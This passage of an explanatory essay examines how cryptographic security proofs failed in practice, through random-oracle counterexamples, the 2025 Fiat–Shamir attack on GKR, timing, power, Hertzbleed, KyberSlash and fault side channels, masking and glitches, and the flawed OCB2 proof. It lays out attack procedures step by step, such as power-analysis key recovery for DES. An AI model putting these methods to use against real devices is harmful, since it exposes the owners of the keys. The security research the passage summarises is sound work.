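Suppose users draw their hash function at random from a family, and let f_s be the function with public seed s. The seed is a short description of the function, and an attacker can use it as an input. Say the attacker wants an x whose hash equals f_x(x). If the hash function is a random oracle with 256-bit outputs, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−256. If it is f_s, then x = s always works, because both values are f_s(s).

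The scheme uses this difference as a trap, which Canetti and colleagues build in three steps:

1. Take a secure signature scheme and change the signing procedure. Before signing a message m, the signer checks whether the hash of m equals f_m(m). If it does, the signer reveals the secret key, and otherwise signs as usual. With a random oracle, the trap practically never opens. With f_s, an attacker asks for a signature on s and gets the key. But users could avoid the trap by choosing a different family.
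2. To cover every family, number all the programs that could compute one. The message now names a program i and a seed s, and the signer runs that program on the message and compares the result with the hash. Every real hash function has some number i, so an attacker can always open the trap. But no single polynomial bounds the running time of all these programs, so signing takes too long for the scheme to count as efficient.
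3. Let the attacker do the work. The message also contains a short proof, of a kind that Silvio Micali had devised, that program i gives the right value. The signer checks only this proof, which takes polynomial time. The attacker can produce it quickly because a usable hash function is fast to compute.

A designer could add the same trap to practically any scheme without weakening it in the model.

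Defenders of the model usually reply that no sensible designer would write a signing procedure that gives away the key. Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural" and do not suggest that any published scheme fails this way. Bellare and Rogaway had already excluded schemes that depend on the particular hash function, but this rules out only the first step of the construction, because the final scheme works against all hash functions at once. *The Random Oracle Model* gives a more practical defence. A proof in the model rules out every "hash-generic" attack, meaning one that works for any hash function, and nobody had broken a practical scheme that had such a proof and used a good hash function.

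### The Fiat–Shamir transform

The 2025 attack concerns a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 for turning an interactive proof into one that needs no back-and-forth. Quanta Magazine explains it with a student who claims to have solved 100 homework problems. The student first commits to all the answers, and the professor then picks ten at random to mark. If half the answers are wrong, the ten the professor picks will all be right about once in 1,700 times. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the student hashes the commitment and uses the output to decide which ten answers to reveal. The student doesn't need a professor, because anyone can repeat the hash and check the result later.

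The student can now cheat by changing an answer and hashing again until the choice is favourable, so real protocols make favourable challenges far rarer. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*. If one challenge in 2^256 lets a prover cheat and the prover can compute 2^50 hashes, the chance of cheating successfully in the random oracle model is 2^−206.

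David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the transform secure in that model in 1996. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, uses the transform. Blockchains also use it when they hand large computations to outside computers and require proofs of the results. *VRMaaS* (2026) applies it to AI training, to let a customer check that a provider used the agreed reward model, which scores another model's answers. The proposal treats the hash function Poseidon2 as a random oracle. Under that assumption, making Q queries adds at most Q/2^κ to a cheat's chance of success, where κ is the output length in bits. For 2^80 queries and a 250-bit output, this bound is 2^−170.

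In the early 2000s, researchers constructed interactive protocols that the transform makes insecure, whichever real hash function it uses. These protocols were also artificial. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

### A proof of a false statement

In October 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked Ron Rothblum to review the announcement of a planned bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir with a popular hash function. He was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about the earlier counterexamples. He began working with two of the cryptographers, and together they wrote *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025).

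They attacked the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. A prover uses it to show that a program, written as a circuit of additions and multiplications, gives a claimed output on some secret input. If there are two outputs, the verifier takes the straight line through the claimed values, with the first at X = 0 and the second at X = 1, and checks it against the line through the true values at a random point r. Two different lines meet at most once, so in a number system with 2^128 elements a false claim passes this check with probability at most 2^−128.

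Khovratovich and colleagues designed a circuit that outputs γ and γ − 1, where γ is a hash value. The two outputs always differ, so the claim that both are zero is false. The verifier checks this claim by comparing two lines at a point r. The true line is γ − X and the claimed line is zero everywhere, so they meet only at X = γ. Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of a digest of the circuit, the claimed output and the commitment to the secret input. The circuit computes this same hash and uses it as γ, so the verifier compares the lines at the one point where they agree. The prover can then do the rest of the proof honestly.

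The prover supplies the circuit's digest as the secret input, much as the 1998 attacker sends the signer the seed. Writing the digest into the circuit instead would change the circuit, and therefore its digest. The attack works for any hash function, because the circuit can include whichever one the system uses. Programs that receive a description of themselves also matter in the theory of AI agents.

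A false claim about such an odd circuit does no harm in itself. But Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that, for any program and any desired output, someone can write a second program that always computes the same results as the first, and still "prove" that the second program gave the desired output. A dishonest student could replace the professor's grading program with one that awards identical marks, then "prove" that a set of wrong answers received full marks. Testing what the program computes would not reveal the problem. Checking that the circuit contains no hash function is not enough either, because a less practical version of the attack uses a circuit that can run other programs and receives the hash function as part of its input.

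The attack works against GKR-based systems that use Fiat–Shamir and allow secret inputs, provided the prover can choose or rewrite the program. The interactive protocol is still secure. Kalai told Communications of the ACM that she and three colleagues had proved Fiat–Shamir sound for GKR under standard assumptions. The two results are compatible because their theorem covers only computations without a secret input, and the attacker needs that input to supply the digest. Polyhedra sold a version of the vulnerable system as Expander. Khovratovich and colleagues warned the company before posting their paper, and it quickly released a patch based on their suggestions.

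The guarantee failed on fit, because the theorem describes a system in which everyone has to query an oracle, whereas the real system contains a program that computes the hash. The theorem doesn't cover the designer's replacement of the oracle with that program. One could also blame the attacker model, since a real attacker has the hash function's code, but the attacker has it only because of that replacement.

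### Repairs and further attacks

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping circuits too shallow to compute the hash function, either by using a deeper hash function or by making the prover commit to intermediate values, but they leave open whether this is secure. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) call such restrictions highly impractical because hash functions are simple by design and proof systems have to handle large programs.

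Their alternative makes the prover solve a puzzle before computing the challenge, and the puzzle takes longer to solve than the whole circuit takes to run. The proof includes the solution, which the verifier can check quickly, but the circuit cannot run long enough to find it. Arnon and Yogev prove this secure in a revised model in which circuits can also query the random oracle. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir is insecure in that model, so the model captures the attack the original missed. Their security proof covers only three-message protocols, and they warn that attackers might exploit the hash function's code in other ways.

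Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack beyond GKR to systems that run a program to generate the statement they prove, including variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. He also proved that security can be restored simply by making the first challenge depend on the generated statement and not on the program that generates it.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes a more ordinary mistake in six of these systems, including Expander. Their programmers did not always include the whole public claim in the hash before computing the challenge, so an attacker could prove impossible statements. This is also a failure of fit, but correcting the code fixes it, whereas the 2025 attack works on code that follows the specification exactly.

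Some recent theorems state this limit explicitly. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves a result about the interactive protocol and, citing the 2025 attack, makes no claim about the Fiat–Shamir version.

### What such a proof is worth

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about the meaning of their result that they wrote three separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction. He also pointed out that it undermines the purpose of a reduction, because breaking every real version of a scheme may not make the famous hard problem behind its proof any easier to solve. Goldreich accepted the model as a sanity check that can expose a bad scheme, but denied that passing it is any evidence for a good one. He advised against publishing proofs in the model while people misunderstood them.

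Halevi would "much rather" have standards with random oracle proofs than without them, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks, often the easiest to find. But he was uneasy that nobody could explain why the method worked. There might be attacks nobody had found yet, or the schemes in use might share some feature that made them safe.

The 2025 result suggests that this feature might be the attacker's ability to choose which program a proof is about. Khovratovich and colleagues note that Fiat and Shamir's method was originally used for identification schemes built around particular mathematical problems, whereas modern proof systems handle general computations, which can include the hash function itself. A forger attacking ML-DSA can choose messages but cannot supply a program. I think Halevi's view is more convincing for schemes like this, because decades of attacks have produced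 no comparable failure. For systems that accept programs from strangers, a proof in the original model is much weaker evidence, because the model leaves out the attacker's ability to submit a program that computes the hash function.

Experts also disagree about the practical danger. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) calls the attack "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to lead to a real-world break, though he thinks it rules out any general security proof for Fiat–Shamir. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that he worried more about programming errors in the near term, and OtterSec's findings eight months later support him. Canetti replied that programmers often modify code for different operating systems, so someone could slip a malicious version past reviewers. Yogev thought attackers could use the method to steal money.

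Their disagreement is part of a wider dispute over provable security, but here cryptographers can also try to remove the idealisation. In *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, Guan and Yogev prove that a well-known Fiat–Shamir construction can be secure without a random oracle if its components have special properties.

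## Side channels: keys recovered from timing, power and processor speed

Security proofs idealise the computer as well as the hash function. In the games that define secure encryption and signatures, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A real computer also takes time, draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and occasionally makes mistakes, all of which can depend on the secret key. Researchers have used such effects to attack software for SIKE, Kyber and Rainbow without solving the mathematical problems behind the schemes.

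*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) uses the term "secrecy assumption" for the missing condition, which is that people can keep their keys and intermediate results hidden while their computers work. Cryptographers have tried to drop this assumption by proving schemes secure against an attacker who sees part of the computation, but further attacks have shown that those proofs left things out too. A theorem that describes only what an AI agent reads and writes also leaves out physical channels such as timing and power use.

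### A four-digit code in forty tries

Suppose a lock compares a four-digit code with the right one digit by digit and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try all 10,000 codes. If the attacker can also time the lock precisely enough, they can start with 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on. The code with the correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail, because the lock goes on to compare the second digit. Each digit takes at most ten tries, so the code takes at most 40. For a 16-digit code, timing reduces the maximum number of tries from 10^16 to 160.

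*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early attack that used timing to recover passwords from the TENEX operating system. The designer of a lock with a four-digit code can prevent this kind of attack by making the lock always compare all four digits before giving an answer. Programmers apply the same idea to entire cryptographic programs by writing constant-time code. Such code never uses a secret to decide which instruction to run next or which memory address to read, and it avoids instructions that take longer for some numbers than for others.

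### Timing and power in the 1990s

Kocher's 1996 paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, made cryptographers widely aware of the danger of side channels. RSA and Diffie–Hellman both raise a number to a secret power. A simple program works through the secret exponent bit by bit, squaring a running value each time and doing an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Kocher's attack relies on some multiplications taking slightly longer than others.

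An attacker who knows the first few bits of the key can repeat the computation up to that point for each recorded message and predict how long the next multiplication would take. Subtracting these predictions from the measured total times makes the totals less scattered if the next bit is 1, and more scattered if it is 0, because then the multiplication never happened. Kocher tried this on a 120-megahertz PC with 250 timings per decision. His formula predicted that he would choose correctly about 84% of the time, and he did so in 88.5% of trials. A wrong choice spoils all later predictions, so the attacker notices and can go back to correct it.

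Adding random delays gives limited protection, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough when the natural variation is 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a variation of one second, a hundred times as much, raises the number to about 10 million. Each operation then takes several seconds longer, and an attacker who collects enough timings still succeeds. Kocher recommended multiplying each message by a secret random number before the computation and removing its effect afterwards, so that the attacker can't predict the intermediate values. He noted that even this does not provably prevent timing attacks.

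Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, did the same with electricity. They put a small resistor in a chip's power line and recorded the voltage across it, which equipment costing less than $400 could do. Some programs revealed their keys in a single recording, because different instructions draw visibly different amounts of power. For fainter signals they used statistics, and their example was DES, an older standard cipher with a 56-bit key:

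1. The attacker records the power use of about a thousand encryptions.
2. The attacker guesses six bits of the key and uses the guess to predict one intermediate bit in each encryption.
3. The attacker sorts the recordings into two piles by the predicted bit and subtracts one pile's average from the other's.
4. A wrong guess sorts the recordings almost at random, so the difference is close to zero. The right guess leaves spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit.

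A DES round uses eight groups of six key bits. Each group has 64 possible values, so 512 guesses yield 48 bits of the key. Trying all values of the other eight bits takes 256 more. A search through every DES key would take up to 2^56 guesses, or about 7 × 10^16. In one measurement, the signal was several times smaller than the ordinary variation in the current, but averaging 10,000 recordings made it visible.

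Kocher and his co-authors had extracted keys from almost 50 products. They blamed the division of labour between cipher designers, software developers and chip makers, who each make assumptions that the others don't check.

### Hertzbleed: the same instructions at a different speed

For two decades, an attacker who wanted power readings needed a probe on the device or access to a power meter built into it. In 2022, *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues) showed that an attacker can instead time the device's responses over a network.

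Modern Intel and AMD processors run above their base speed when they can and slow down when they reach a power limit. Their power use depends partly on the numbers they handle. When Wang and colleagues had a processor shift the same value over and over, it dropped from 4.4 to 4.3 gigahertz more often if the value contained 48 ones than if it contained 16. Constant-time code fixes the number of clock cycles a computation takes, but here the length of a cycle depended on the data.

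The processor changes speed according to its power use over millions of cycles, so the attacker needs a single key bit to affect a long stretch of computation. SIKE made this possible. The receiver combines two points from the sender's ciphertext with a secret number, working through the number bit by bit. An attacker who knows the earlier bits can choose points that cause a special case only if the next bit differs from the one before it. The program then produces a zero, and the formulas keep producing zeros from it for the rest of the computation. Handling zeros takes less power, so the processor runs faster and the reply comes sooner.

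Wang and colleagues attacked two production libraries, one from Cloudflare and one from Microsoft, both written to run in constant time. The server had an ordinary desktop processor with default settings, and the attacker was on the same network. Against Cloudflare's library, the attacker sent 300 identical requests at once and timed the last reply, which took at most about 660.2 milliseconds in the zero case and at least 662.5 otherwise. The attacker repeated this 400 times for each of 364 bits, about 44 million requests in all, then completed the key by trying all 16,384 values of the last 14 bits.

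The attack recovered a full key from Cloudflare's library in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Both libraries ran SIKE-751, the largest version, so choosing larger parameters does not prevent the attack. The smallest version gives an equally strong timing signal.

SIKE's conversion, which had stopped the 2016 attack with manipulated points, did not help either. The receiver rejects all of these dishonest ciphertexts, but only after running the computation whose speed reveals the bit. Wang and colleagues write that they "do not claim to invalidate SIKE's proof of security". The guarantee failed because its attacker model does not include an attacker who can measure how long the computation takes.

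Cloudflare and Microsoft repaired their libraries by checking the points before using them, which slowed this part of the scheme by 5% and 11% respectively. A mathematical attack broke SIKE a month after Hertzbleed became public, but the leak isn't specific to SIKE. The researchers' question-and-answer page, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reports that by May 2023 they had extended the method to constant-time code for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, and for Classic McEliece. They could also read pixels that Chrome was displaying from another website.

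According to the same page, Intel and AMD did not plan to change the processors' built-in code. Turning off the speed boost usually stops the leak, but it slows the processor so much that the researchers advise against it. Intel instead gave programmers guidance on hardening their software, so each library has to find and protect its own vulnerable computations.

### KyberSlash: a division that came back

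Hertzbleed exploited a feature of the processor, while KyberSlash needed only a compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions, to produce instructions whose running time depended on secret data.

When a Kyber program decrypts a message, it decides whether each of 256 numbers is closer to zero or to half of 3329. The official reference code did this by dividing by 3329, and division instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is faster, so the programmers had reason to think the finished program would contain no division instructions. Anyone who inspected the compiled code would probably have seen a multiplication. But GCC, a widely used compiler, generally keeps the division when set to produce a small program instead of a fast one, as is common for small devices. Bernstein and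 colleagues found that for one family of processors, a 2024 version kept the division even when set to optimize for speed.

The November 2023 version of the reference code had the problem in two places. KyberSlash1 is in the decryption step, and KyberSlash2 is in the encryption step, where a division compresses the ciphertext. A sender doesn't need to hide how long this division takes, because the ciphertext is public. But the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform makes the receiver encrypt the decrypted message again, so the timing depends on a message the attacker should not learn. An attacker can recover the key piece by piece by choosing ciphertexts that decrypt differently depending on a small part of the key.

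Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated KyberSlash1 on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap small computer, with the attacker's program running on the same processor. They recovered a Kyber512 key in all ten trials, in two to four hours each and with about 1.8 million decryptions. On a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, KyberSlash2 recovered a Kyber768 key within four minutes in all ten trials, using 24,576 decryptions. Sending the ciphertexts took most of that time. The attack also worked when a separate device did the timing. On a more powerful processor, recovering the one key they attacked took almost 37 million decryptions.

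The maintainers of the affected libraries soon released patches. Kocher's 1996 paper had listed division instructions and compiler optimisations as sources of timing leaks, yet the people who wrote and reviewed the most prominent code in NIST's contest missed the problem. Published warnings evidently need to be backed by tools that check for the hazard. Bernstein and colleagues extended Valgrind, a program that monitors other programs as they run, to flag any variable-time instruction that touches secret data. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found further suspicious cases. They also propose programming methods that make it possible to prove that code contains no such instructions.

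As with Hertzbleed, the security proof for Kyber does not cover attackers who measure how long the computation takes. Constant-time code was supposed to make that omission harmless, but some programs compiled from constant-time source code were not constant-time themselves.

### Faults and attacks on the new standards

Attackers can also cause errors on purpose, for example by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply so that it skips an instruction. *Recovering Rainbow's Secret Key with a First-Order Fault Attack* (Aulbach, Kovats and colleagues, 2022) describes two such attacks on optimised Rainbow code for the Cortex-M4. Each needs a single skipped instruction per signature and a moderate number of faulty signatures. One attack reveals enough of the secret change of variables to compute the complete key with negligible effort, for every Rainbow parameter set. The other uncovers the transformation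 that mixes Rainbow's outputs, after which the old Kipnis–Shamir attack can recover the rest of the key.

Their paper appeared three months after Beullens's attack, which ran on a laptop but left the largest finalist version far too hard for anyone to break. An attacker who can disturb the signing device can break that version about as easily as the smallest.

Researchers have since measured leaks from implementations of NIST's lattice standards. To sign with ML-DSA, a device multiplies secret polynomials by a public one, so each secret coefficient is multiplied by a number the attacker knows. *Zirah* (2026), a design for a signing device, cites an attack in which Chen and colleagues recovered a secret coefficient with 99.99% confidence from 157 power recordings of the reference code running on a small microcontroller. One coefficient is only a small part of the key, but the device processes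 all the others in the same operation.

An observer learns less from timing ML-DSA. A signer has to discard any attempt that would reveal something about the key and start again, so some signatures take longer than others. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) finds that on one cheap microcontroller each attempt adds 28.91 milliseconds, while other variation amounts to only 0.27 milliseconds, so anyone who can time the device can count the attempts. The paper does not try or claim to recover a key from the count, but it mentions BLISS, an earlier lattice signature scheme whose discarded attempts leaked information that people first thought useless and later used to recover keys.

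Attackers can target the step in ML-KEM that rejects dishonest ciphertexts. An attacker slightly alters an honest ciphertext and measures the device's power use while it compares the altered ciphertext with the re-encrypted one. If decryption still gives the original message, the two ciphertexts differ slightly, and if it doesn't, they differ almost everywhere. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) explains that this difference can reveal the private key even when the code runs in constant time. Some designers compare hashes of the two ciphertexts instead, but attackers have found ways to tell the two cases apart from the power used during hashing.

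### Splitting a secret into random shares

Shielding a chip or smoothing its power use protects only against the channels the designer has thought of. Ishai and colleagues called the threat from other channels a "risk of the unknown" and wanted a defence that would work however the information got out. They built on masking, which engineers were already using. Several masked designs had not been proven secure, and attackers had broken some of them.

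Masking splits each secret bit into random shares. To hide a bit a, the device picks a random bit a₁ and computes a₂ = a ⊕ a₁, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If a is 0, the shares are (0, 0) or (1, 1), and if a is 1, they are (0, 1) or (1, 0). Either share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever a is. The device recombines the shares only when it has the final output.

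Some operations are easy to do on shares. Flipping a only requires flipping a₁. Multiplying two secret bits is harder, because every share of one has to meet every share of the other:

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂.

Adding the first two terms directly would be a mistake. Their sum is a₁(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b, which is always 0 if b is 0 but is 1 half the time if b is 1. An attacker who watched that one wire for long enough would learn b. The device therefore draws a new random bit z, keeps it as one share of the result, and adds the products to it one at a time to get the other share:

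(((z ⊕ a₁b₁) ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁) ⊕ a₂b₂.

Every partial sum now includes z, so each wire again looks like a coin flip.

Ishai and colleagues turned this into a theorem with an explicit attacker, in what cryptographers now call the probing model. The attacker may read any t wires in the circuit during each clock cycle, and may choose different wires in the next. The theorem shows how to convert any circuit into one that does the same job while the t wires reveal nothing, meaning that someone with no access to the inside could have produced the same readings. The basic version needs only good random bits, with no hardness assumption. It splits each bit into 2t + 1 shares, so one multiplication becomes (2t + 1)² multiplications, which is 9 for t = 1 and 121 for t = 5.

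The number t represents the attacker's budget, because a laboratory station that can hold five probes on a chip costs much more than a station with one. Ishai and colleagues would have preferred to protect against an attacker who reads every wire, but that is impossible in general, because no method exists for making any program unreadable while keeping it working.

### Glitches

The theorem treats each wire as having one value per clock cycle. On a real chip, signals arrive at slightly different times, and a gate reacts to each arrival, so its output may switch several times before it settles. Engineers call the temporary values glitches. Switching uses most of the power.

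Suppose that all wires in the multiplication above start at 0 and that the random bit z arrives last. Until it does, the final wire carries

a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂ = ab,

which is the secret product without any mask. If ab = 0, the wire stays at 0 and then switches only if z is 1, so it switches 0.5 times on average. If ab = 1, it switches once before z arrives and again if z is 1, which makes 1.5 times on average. An attacker can see this difference in the power use, although the value that the wire finally settles on is perfectly random.

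In *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005) analysed masked gates that engineers had proposed or patented. They examined all 1,024 combinations of input changes for a masked AND gate. Without glitches, the gate uses the same energy on average whether the secret result is 0 or 1, but when delays between the signals cause glitches, ordinary power analysis works. They concluded that the 2003 model "needs to be updated".

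Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald confirmed this on a chip the same year, in *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*. They manufactured a chip that could run one unmasked and two masked versions of AES, and counted how many power measurements an attacker needs. All three had helped design one of the masking schemes and prove that its intermediate values are independent of the message.

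| AES version on the chip | Attack on stored values | Attack on logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 120,000 | 25,000 |
| Masked, scheme by Oswald and colleagues | failed with 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Masked, scheme by Akkar and Giraud | failed with 1,000,000 | 130,000 |

As the proof predicted, masking protected the stored values, which change only once per cycle. The attack on logic gates needed only 20% more measurements against the first masked version than against an unmasked one. To check that glitches were responsible, the researchers simulated the masked version's circuit with and without signal delays. Without delays, the amount of switching no longer depended on the data.

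The attack relied on a detailed simulation of the chip, which an outsider would rarely have. Simpler predictions of the power use mostly failed, even against the unmasked version. Still, in *Pinpointing the Side-Channel Leakage of Masked AES Hardware Implementations* (2006), Mangard and Schramm later called glitches the biggest practical threat to masked hardware. These guarantees failed because the proofs, though correct about the algorithm, did not fit the chip, which computed extra values that the algorithm does not contain.

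### Larger models

Cryptographers responded by letting the attacker in their model see more. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) describes the extended probing model, which accounts for glitches by letting a probe on a wire reveal every signal that feeds into it, back to the last register. A register is a storage cell that updates once per clock cycle, so glitches cannot pass through it. The extended model thus covers every order in which signals might arrive.

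The multiplication above fails in this model, as it should, because a probe on the final wire reveals all four shares. A designer can repair it by first storing r = a₁b₂ ⊕ z and s = a₂b₁ ⊕ z in registers. The shares of the result are then a₁b₁ ⊕ r and a₂b₂ ⊕ s. A probe on the first reveals a₁, b₁ and r, but z masks r, so the attacker learns nothing about a or b. Domain-oriented masking, a scheme from 2016, uses this idea, which adds delay. Threshold implementations, from 2006, instead split each computation into parts, none of which receives all the shares of any secret.

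Chips also leak when one value replaces another. If a register holds a₁ and the device overwrites it with a₂, the register switches only if the two shares differ, which happens only if a is 1. Wang and colleagues measured this dependence on changing bits in the processors they attacked in *Hertzbleed*. *aLEAKator* (2025), which presents a tool for checking masked hardware and software, reviews the models that cover these transitions. The robust probing model of 2018 can include glitches, transitions, or both. A relaxed version from 2024 accounts for which signals stay stable.

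Another extension, *Private Circuits II* (2006) by Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, covers faults caused by an attacker who can change the values on any number of wires anywhere in the circuit. Earlier work had assumed that some part of the chip was safe from tampering.

Another objection to the probing model was that a power meter gives a blurred reading of everything at once, rather than exact readings of a few wires. A limit on the total amount of leakage is also hard to verify in practice. In 2013, Prouff and Rivain worked out a more realistic model in which the attacker gets a noisy reading of every intermediate value, but proofs in it were difficult. *Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, 2014) showed that anything an attacker learns from sufficiently noisy readings could also be learned by an attacker who gets each value exactly with some small probability and otherwise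 gets nothing. Because of this reduction, the simpler probing proofs also apply to noisy power measurements.

This also explains why more shares help. If the attacker learns each share with probability 1/10, they learn all the shares of a bit with probability 1/100 when there are two shares and 1/10,000 when there are four. The attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the device's work grows roughly with the square of that number. But if the readings are so clear that the attacker learns each share with probability 9/10, they still recover a bit split into four shares about two times in three.

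*Unifying Leakage Models on a Rényi Day* points out that the 2013 proof relies on some components never leaking, and that the 2014 reduction weakens the bound by a factor that depends on the size of the number system. That loss matters more for Kyber, which calculates with 3,329 different numbers, than for a circuit that handles single bits. The paper proves a tighter bound using a different measure of noise.

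### Whether the repairs converge

Some attacks have become measurably harder. On the 2005 chip, masking raised the number of measurements needed for an attack on stored values from 120,000 to more than a million. Better masking schemes have since dealt with the glitches that let attackers get around masking. Programmers can now test compiled code for the mistake behind KyberSlash. The enlarged models precisely describe several effects that surprised people in 2005. None of these gains depends on an attacker's ignorance, and a new attack on another channel does not undo them.

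Many devices lack this protection because it takes a lot of work to add. *Zirah* notes that masking all of ML-DSA, including its random values, hash function and rejection checks, takes far more engineering work than masking the two products that Chen and colleagues' attack makes an obvious target. Some masked implementations can still be vulnerable. According to *The Price of Peeking* (2026), researchers have targeted masked Kyber software that processes its shares one after another, which gives the attacker a separate reading of each.

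New proofs do not always use the newer models. *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026) came 21 years after Mangard and colleagues' chip and offers machine-checked proofs for masked post-quantum hardware, but it uses the 2003 model with a single probe. It explicitly makes no claim about glitches or transitions and leaves these harder cases to future work. An engineer who read only that a computer had checked the proof could easily overestimate what it covers.

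The models also assume how many wires an attacker can read and how noisy the readings are. No proof can supply these numbers, which depend on equipment that keeps improving. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) challenges the limit of t wires with attacks that capture a snapshot of a chip's state. Against such attacks, a handful of extra shares may not be enough. Like Rainbow's designers, designers of masked hardware have to rely on the best attack they know and add a margin.

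Ishai and colleagues hoped that a designer would need to predict only how much information leaks, whatever the channel. This was an advance over defending against each channel separately, and it is the best argument that the cycle of attack and repair is making progress. But the amount that leaks turned out to depend on physical details, because a glitch can make one wire briefly carry information from several. The repairs seem to be converging for an attacker with known instruments and a limited budget, but the 2003 paper had already ruled out a general defence against an attacker who can read everything.

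## OCB2, SSH and WPA2: a wrong proof and two true proofs that missed the attack

In most of the breaks so far, the security proof was correct and some other part of the guarantee failed. The proof for OCB2, an encryption method from 2004, was wrong. Nobody noticed for almost fourteen years, during which OCB2 became an international standard. The proofs for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, and for WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks, had no known mistakes, but attackers could still read data that the proofs seemed to protect.

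### OCB2: a condition that the scheme did not meet

OCB2 provides authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender attaches a short tag to each ciphertext, and the receiver rejects the ciphertext if the tag doesn't match. An attacker who produces a new ciphertext with a valid tag has made a forgery.

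A block cipher such as AES scrambles 128 bits at a time, so longer messages need a rule for applying it repeatedly, called a mode of operation. OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask that depends on the block's position. The sender picks a nonce N, a number to use only once with a given key, and encrypts it to get L = E(N). The mask for position i is 2^i L, where doubling is an operation in a finite field. An ordinary message block M becomes

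C = E(M ⊕ 2^i L) ⊕ 2^i L,

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and undoes itself when applied twice. For the last block, OCB2 leaves out the outer mask. It computes E(x ⊕ 2^i L), where x encodes the length of that block, and combines the result with the message.

Phillip Rogaway, who designed OCB2, proved it secure in two steps. He first showed that the masked cipher behaves like a separate random scrambling at each position, and then that a mode built from such scramblings is secure. The first step requires that nobody use the masked cipher both with and without the outer mask at the same position under the same nonce. If someone does so on the same input, the two outputs differ by 2^i L, which exposes the secret mask.

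Rogaway stated this condition, but OCB2 doesn't always meet it. Suppose the sender encrypts a two-block message. The block in position 1 isn't the last, so it gets the outer mask. If an attacker then sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext with the same nonce, position 1 holds the last block, and the receiver uses the version without the outer mask. The rule against repeating a nonce doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the sender.

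The simplest attack needs one encryption, one decryption and a few ⊕ operations, and it works every time, whatever block cipher OCB2 uses. Rogaway's bound on the masked cipher was 9.5q²/2^128 for q uses. The attack uses the masked cipher five times, so according to the theorem it should have succeeded at most about once in 2^120 attempts.

### How the error came to light

Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof to study it and look for possible improvements when they noticed a small gap. They believed that OCB2 was secure and tried to close the gap, but after several failed attempts they found a forgery instead. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018), they reported that they could forge almost any message but that their attacks "do not break the privacy of OCB2". Two weeks later Bertram Poettering announced an attack on confidentiality, and three days after that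 Tetsu Iwata showed how to recover complete messages. The four researchers combined their results in 2019.

Part of the confidentiality theorem still holds. An attacker who can obtain encryptions but not decryptions learns nothing, because encryption alone never uses both versions at one position. In 2013, other researchers published a proof that they said covered every version of OCB, but it was also wrong about OCB2.

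OCB2 had been in an ISO standard since 2009. In January 2019 the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that OCB2 "should no longer be used", and the ISO/IEC (2020) edition dropped it. OCB's designers later complained that nobody on the committee had told them about the plan to standardise OCB2. If told, they would have replied that they had already abandoned it for a cleaner successor, OCB3. Patents had kept OCB2 out of most open-source libraries, which probably limited the damage but also made it hard to find the commercial products that used it. Bernstein (2018) called the OCB2 story "terrifying", while noting that OCB3 seemed safe and that Rogaway had recommended it for years.

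The attack doesn't work on OCB1 and OCB3 because they keep the two versions separate. OCB1 gives the last block its own mask. OCB3 treats a full last block like any other block and gives a partial one a separate mask. Adding the missing outer mask to the last block repairs OCB2 and requires one more ⊕ operation per message. The researchers proved the repaired version secure, but it is incompatible with the original. OCB's designers now think that leaving out such operations made the scheme and its proof more complicated for an insignificant gain in speed.

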